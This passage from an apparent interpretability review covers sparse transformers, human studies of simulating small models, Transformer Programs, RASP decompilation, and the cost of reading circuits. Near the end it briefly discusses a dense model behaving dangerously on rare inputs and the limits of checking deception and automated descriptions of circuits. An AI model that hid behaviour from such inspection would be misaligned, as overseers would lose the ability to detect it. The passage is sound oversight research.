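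### Experts with jobs of their own

Mixtures of experts, which send each token to only a few sub-networks, come closest to having functional modules by design. But according to *Sparse Transformer*, the units that standard mixtures activate are still polysemantic.

The model in that paper resembles a mixture of experts in which each expert is a single neuron, because only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at once. In the GPT-4o-mini labelling test where this model scored 87%, a dense model with just as many neurons scored 67%, so the improvement came from limiting activity rather than from the extra width. The researchers found circuits by beam search, which extends several promising sets of neurons in parallel and keeps the best. They estimate that reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide for the same loss, which may be manageable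 because mixtures of experts already widen their layers by 8 to 64 times.

Some mixture-of-experts models are designed to have readable experts. Yang and colleagues published one, MoE-X, in 2025, and Draye and colleagues name it as a promising design to combine with sparse attention. Golechha and colleagues describe another, Monet, as learning to send different types of input to different experts without anyone assigning the types. A reader of such a network still has to find out afterwards which type of input each expert handles, and with many experts that probably means automated labelling.

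Gradient routing, a related method, avoids some of this work because the developers decide in advance which task each expert will learn. They can then remove an ability by removing its expert, which also directly tests whether the expert does its assigned task. However, a person or a program has to sort the training examples by task, and a reader would still need to examine an expert's internals to learn how it does its task.

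## How much of a network a person can read

A person could read only a limited amount of a network, even if every unit had a correct name and every circuit were faithful. They would still have to follow how the parts combine, keep track of intermediate results and notice errors. Experiments with much simpler models suggest that people struggle with this sooner than one might expect.

### Working through a model by hand

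Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online to test simulatability in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a yes or no) and a tiny neural network. The inputs were made-up numbers, so knowledge of a subject couldn't help. For the regression and the network, a worksheet listed every multiplication and addition, so participants only had to do the arithmetic.

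The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. For this "what if" question, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no worksheet for new ones. The analysis covers the 930 people who said they had made a full effort and passed a basic addition check. Participants who guessed would have been right half the time on each question.

| Model | Computed the output correctly | Answered "what if" correctly | Both correct |
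|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54% for the neural network is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so many people could complete the calculation without learning enough to predict the effect of a small change. This weakens simulatability as a definition of legibility, because someone can pass the test without understanding the calculation.

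Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs for each prediction. A path through five branches of a decision tree takes 17 operations, and a path through ten takes 32. People took longer to answer both questions when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on one neural network. But decision trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. Slack and colleagues suggest that people struggle beyond about 100 operations. This figure is tentative because only the neural networks needed that many, so people may have struggled with the type of model rather than its size.

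Lage and colleagues found a similar pattern for sets of decision rules in six earlier experiments with 900 participants in total. People took longer with more complex rules but were not significantly less accurate. For models of this size, people may run short of time before they become less accurate.

### Small transparent models and their mistakes

People usually want to read a model to catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether transparency helps with this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied features such as floor area by fixed weights and added the results.

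The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Each saw a model with either two or eight features, and saw either its weights or only its prediction. The apartments and the rounded predictions were the same for everyone, except for one unusual apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented. Participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

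Seeing a model's weights helped people guess its predictions only when there were few weights. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, while those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw none.

The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights could have spotted this, but they corrected the model less than those who couldn't see them. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. Neither experiment found a significant difference for the less unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms.

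Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and those who saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People could use the information once something drew their attention to the problem.

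The participants in both studies were members of the public doing short paid tasks, so a specialist who spends a day on a circuit may do much better. Still, the pricing model has at most eight weights, all with obvious meanings, and people missed an error they could have found by looking at one of them. Even when a circuit is legible, its readers have to think of the right question. Gao and colleagues predicted that their bracket circuit would fail on long lists, but first they had to think of asking what happens to an average as a list grows.

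### Reading a prediction about a hungry boy

Most of the more recent examples of people reading circuits come from the researchers who built the networks. *Sparse Transformer* describes an 11-neuron circuit for the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", after which the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Neurons in the first layer respond to "for", "something" and "to". Others respond when the text is about a named character who is hungry, and later ones raise the score for "eat".

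The researchers checked this reading by forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" dropped sharply, while those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" rose. This is good evidence that the neuron affects the output roughly as they describe. In 15 further examples, all but one circuit reached at least 95% of the full model's probability with 50 neurons or fewer, and the median was 12 neurons.

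A person can follow twelve neurons, but each of these circuits explains only one prediction. The circuits in weight-sparse transformers cover a whole task, so a reader learns more for the same effort. A harder test of either kind of circuit would adapt Slack and colleagues' "what if" question. Researchers would show a circuit to people who hadn't built the network, change one neuron, and ask them which words the model would now be more likely to predict.

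### Networks that convert into code

The best case for reading without opaque tools is a network that converts into an ordinary computer program by a fixed procedure. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, train transformers under restrictions that make this possible:

1. Each variable has its own place in the residual stream, and no layer can overwrite another layer's output.
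2. Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value.
3. In the standard type of head, each query value matches exactly one key value, and the head copies from the nearest matching token. A second type counts matches instead.
4. Each MLP reads only two variables, so a table of all their possible combinations describes it completely.

During training, the choices are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a head reads the "position" variable. After training, the procedure keeps the most probable option for each choice and writes the result as a Python program. The program computes exactly what the discretised network computes, and a reader can step through it with a standard debugger, which is a transparent tool.

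The programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven small tasks, including reversing a string, sorting, and checking whether brackets match. They reached 98.4% on a harder counting task but only 75.7% on listing symbols in order of frequency. The inputs were at most 8 symbols long, or 16 for the bracket tasks.

The programs also handled a more realistic task, labelling the people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. On a standard score that penalises both missed names and false alarms, where 100 is perfect, the program got 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a comparable standard transformer and 66.2 for giving each word its most common label.

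Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines, not counting the weights that combine its results into an answer. One attention head checks for a 1 when the program is filling an early position and for a 4 when it is filling a later one. Finding a 1 makes the program more likely to put a 1 in the first or second position, and finding a 4 makes it more likely to put a 4 in the third to sixth. Each rule is easy to understand and makes sense for a short list. But the program sorts by adding up many such hints, so a reader who understands every line may still not see why it gets over 99% of lists right, or which ones it will get wrong.

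A human programmer would write a much shorter program than the one training produces. Friedman and colleagues point to a known solution for sorting that needs two layers with one attention head each, whereas their best model used three layers with eight heads each. They think the difference is mainly due to training, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program by hand that training failed to find.

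Converting a network into code doesn't remove the need to name its parts either. The news program sorts words into numbered groups, one of which includes "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match". The program is more likely to label a word as a place if the previous word is in this group. The reader has to decide what the group means, and "prepositions" describes only some of its words.

The programs also get worse on longer inputs and larger vocabularies. Standard transformers do too, but in the hardest setting the programs were more than 50 percentage points behind them. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive" and suggest developing ways to analyse them automatically.

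### Sixteen million lines or three

An exact program can also be far too long to read. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) convert ordinary small transformers into programs in a version of RASP, a language whose operations match a transformer's. They don't restrict the networks in advance, although they replace the normalisation steps with simpler linear ones.

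A network with one layer and four heads that finds the most frequent character in a string translated into a program of 56 lines. A network for the same task with four layers of four heads each translated into 16,201,616 lines. At five seconds a line, reading the longer program would take over 11 working years.

The length comes from writing out every route that information can take. The program starts with two variables, the token and its position. In each layer, each of the four heads produces a new version of every existing variable, so n variables become 5n. The MLP then adds a transformed version of each, which makes 10n. The number of variables therefore grows from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and finally 20,000. Each head also needs a line for every pair of variables, with one as the query and the other as the key, so the last layer alone needs

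4 heads × 2,000 × 2,000 = 16,000,000 lines

Nearly all of these lines were unnecessary. After pruning, both programs had the same three lines. The first averages the tokens in the string, which gives the frequency of each character. The second passes these frequencies on as scores, and the third turns the scores into a prediction.

Huang and colleagues had to search for the readable program. They prune with trained gates, much like the learned masks used on sparse networks, and accept a program if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. The 16-million-line translation needs no such search, but it is too long for anyone to read. Readers of the short program have to rely on tests to know that it matches the network.

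The method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks where the network could handle inputs longer than its training inputs, and on 9 of 14 simple formal languages where it could. It failed on every network that couldn't handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that such networks have no short program to find. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied, though parts of one might.

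### The cost of larger sparse networks

Weight-sparse transformers can do more than these programs, but Gao and colleagues at OpenAI report that enlarging them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable remains a challenge. Even with 10 million nonzero weights, a person reading one a minute would need about 83 working years, and most weights don't yet have a verified label to read.

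Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Chips for neural networks multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so zeros scattered through a block save little work. Many neurons also stop responding to any input during training, which wastes capacity.

Some of this waste is avoidable. Gao and colleagues suggest finding better ways to revive silent neurons, using software designed for sparse calculations, and combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts. But they don't expect networks with scattered zeros to ever match the efficiency of dense ones, and they conclude that nobody will be able to train a leading model this way. They aim instead to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

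### An estimate of reading time

Suppose researchers built such a model and it had a separate circuit for each thing it could do. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they read. The table shows how long one person working 220 days a year would take to read different numbers of circuits at that rate. The last column assumes that practice and better software cut the time to an hour per circuit. The numbers of circuits are illustrative, since nobody knows how many a capable model has.

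| Circuits | At one day each | At one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 month | 2.5 days |
| 1,000 | 4.5 years | 7 months |
| 10,000 | 45 years | 5.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 4,500 years | 570 years |

A team of 100 could read 10,000 circuits in under six months at the slower rate, which is a large but feasible project. The work may take less time, because circuits share parts, and a researcher who has understood a neuron in one circuit doesn't have to work it out again in another.

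But it seems more likely to be too low. Gao and colleagues chose those three circuits because they looked simple, and the class circuits that Zhang found in a vision model had about 11,000 nodes each. Gao and colleagues wrote in their announcement on the AI Alignment Forum that the circuits are often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked in reply how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve many more parts than closing a string does.

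The table also leaves out how circuits affect each other. Ten thousand circuits form about 50 million pairs. If only one pair in a thousand interacted in a way that took a day to understand, the interactions would add 227 years.

### Explaining a dense model with a sparse one

Because dense models need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They train the sparse model to match a finished dense model stage by stage. A translator between the two models, called a bridge, sits before every attention layer and every MLP, so a four-layer model has eight bridges.

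Let d be the dense model's activations at one of these points and s the sparse model's activations at the same point. Each bridge has an encoder E and a decoder D, which training adjusts so that

E(d) ≈ s and D(s) ≈ d

Training also runs hybrids of the two models. For example, the dense model might process the first two layers, then a bridge translates its activations and the sparse model finishes the calculation. The hybrid's predictions should match those of the dense model alone. This is stricter than matching only the final outputs, because the two models have to agree at every point where a hybrid can switch from one to the other.

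A researcher can then find a circuit in the sparse model, change one of its nodes, and translate the change into the dense model. If δ is the change to the sparse activations, the dense model's activations become

d′ = d + D(δ)

Gao and colleagues tried this in two cases. In the first, they changed a channel that records the type of quotation mark, so that a double-quoted string looked like a single-quoted one. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second, they changed a channel that is strongly negative on lines that should end in a colon, such as those beginning with "while". The dense model became more likely to add a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker. They describe both results as preliminary.

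A person who reads a sparse network to understand a dense one is using the sparse network as a post-hoc explainer, not reading the dense network directly. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge between the two networks can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder. The explanation therefore depends on a series of opaque tools, and Rudin's objection that an explainer may compute differently from the original applies again.

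Bridges still have an advantage over ordinary sparse autoencoders, because the sparse model has simple connections as well as readable features. But the sparse model may not match the dense model on rare, important behavior. Suppose the dense model behaves dangerously on one token in a million, and the sparse model's predictions on those tokens differ from the dense model's by a KL divergence of 5, which is very large. Averaged over all the text, that adds only 0.000005 to the measured difference, so neither training nor an average score would be likely to reveal the mismatch.

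Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. This would save computation and give rare behaviour more weight. However, someone would first have to collect the examples, and a good match on them wouldn't guarantee a match on forms of deception that nobody thought to include.

### Leaving the reading to a machine

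Perhaps a language model could read all of a large network, even if people can't. Gao and colleagues see sparse circuits as a natural complement to automated interpretability. They suspect that automated methods lack good basic units, which sparse networks would supply. The language model could read thousands of simple circuits, and people could check the most important ones.

If a language model does most of the reading, a person who relies on its report is again trusting one network to explain another, a dependence that sparse training was supposed to remove. Barez and colleagues also treat automation as a governance problem, and their survey covers guardrails for it and the danger of false confidence from partial understanding.

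The objection doesn't apply to transparent tools, such as a program that lists every part of a Transformer Program that reads a given variable. But such tools can't determine what a variable means or which of 10,000 circuits to examine, so those judgements still require an opaque tool.

Testing a language model's descriptions of circuits reduces the need to trust them but doesn't remove it. Suppose the model describes 10,000 circuits, and researchers check 300 of them at random and find no mistakes. If 1% of the descriptions were wrong, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the researchers can be fairly confident that the true share is lower. But nearly 100 descriptions could still be wrong, and any particular circuit had only a 3% chance of being checked. That may be good enough for a general picture of how the network works, but it is much less reassuring for someone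 who wants to know whether one of the circuits is dangerous.

Even correct descriptions must be in a form a person can use. If the 10,000 descriptions took a page each, someone would still have to shorten them, and the language model would probably do that too. The reader would then depend on the model's choice of what to leave out, which checking individual descriptions would not test. Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case any summary short enough to read would omit something important.
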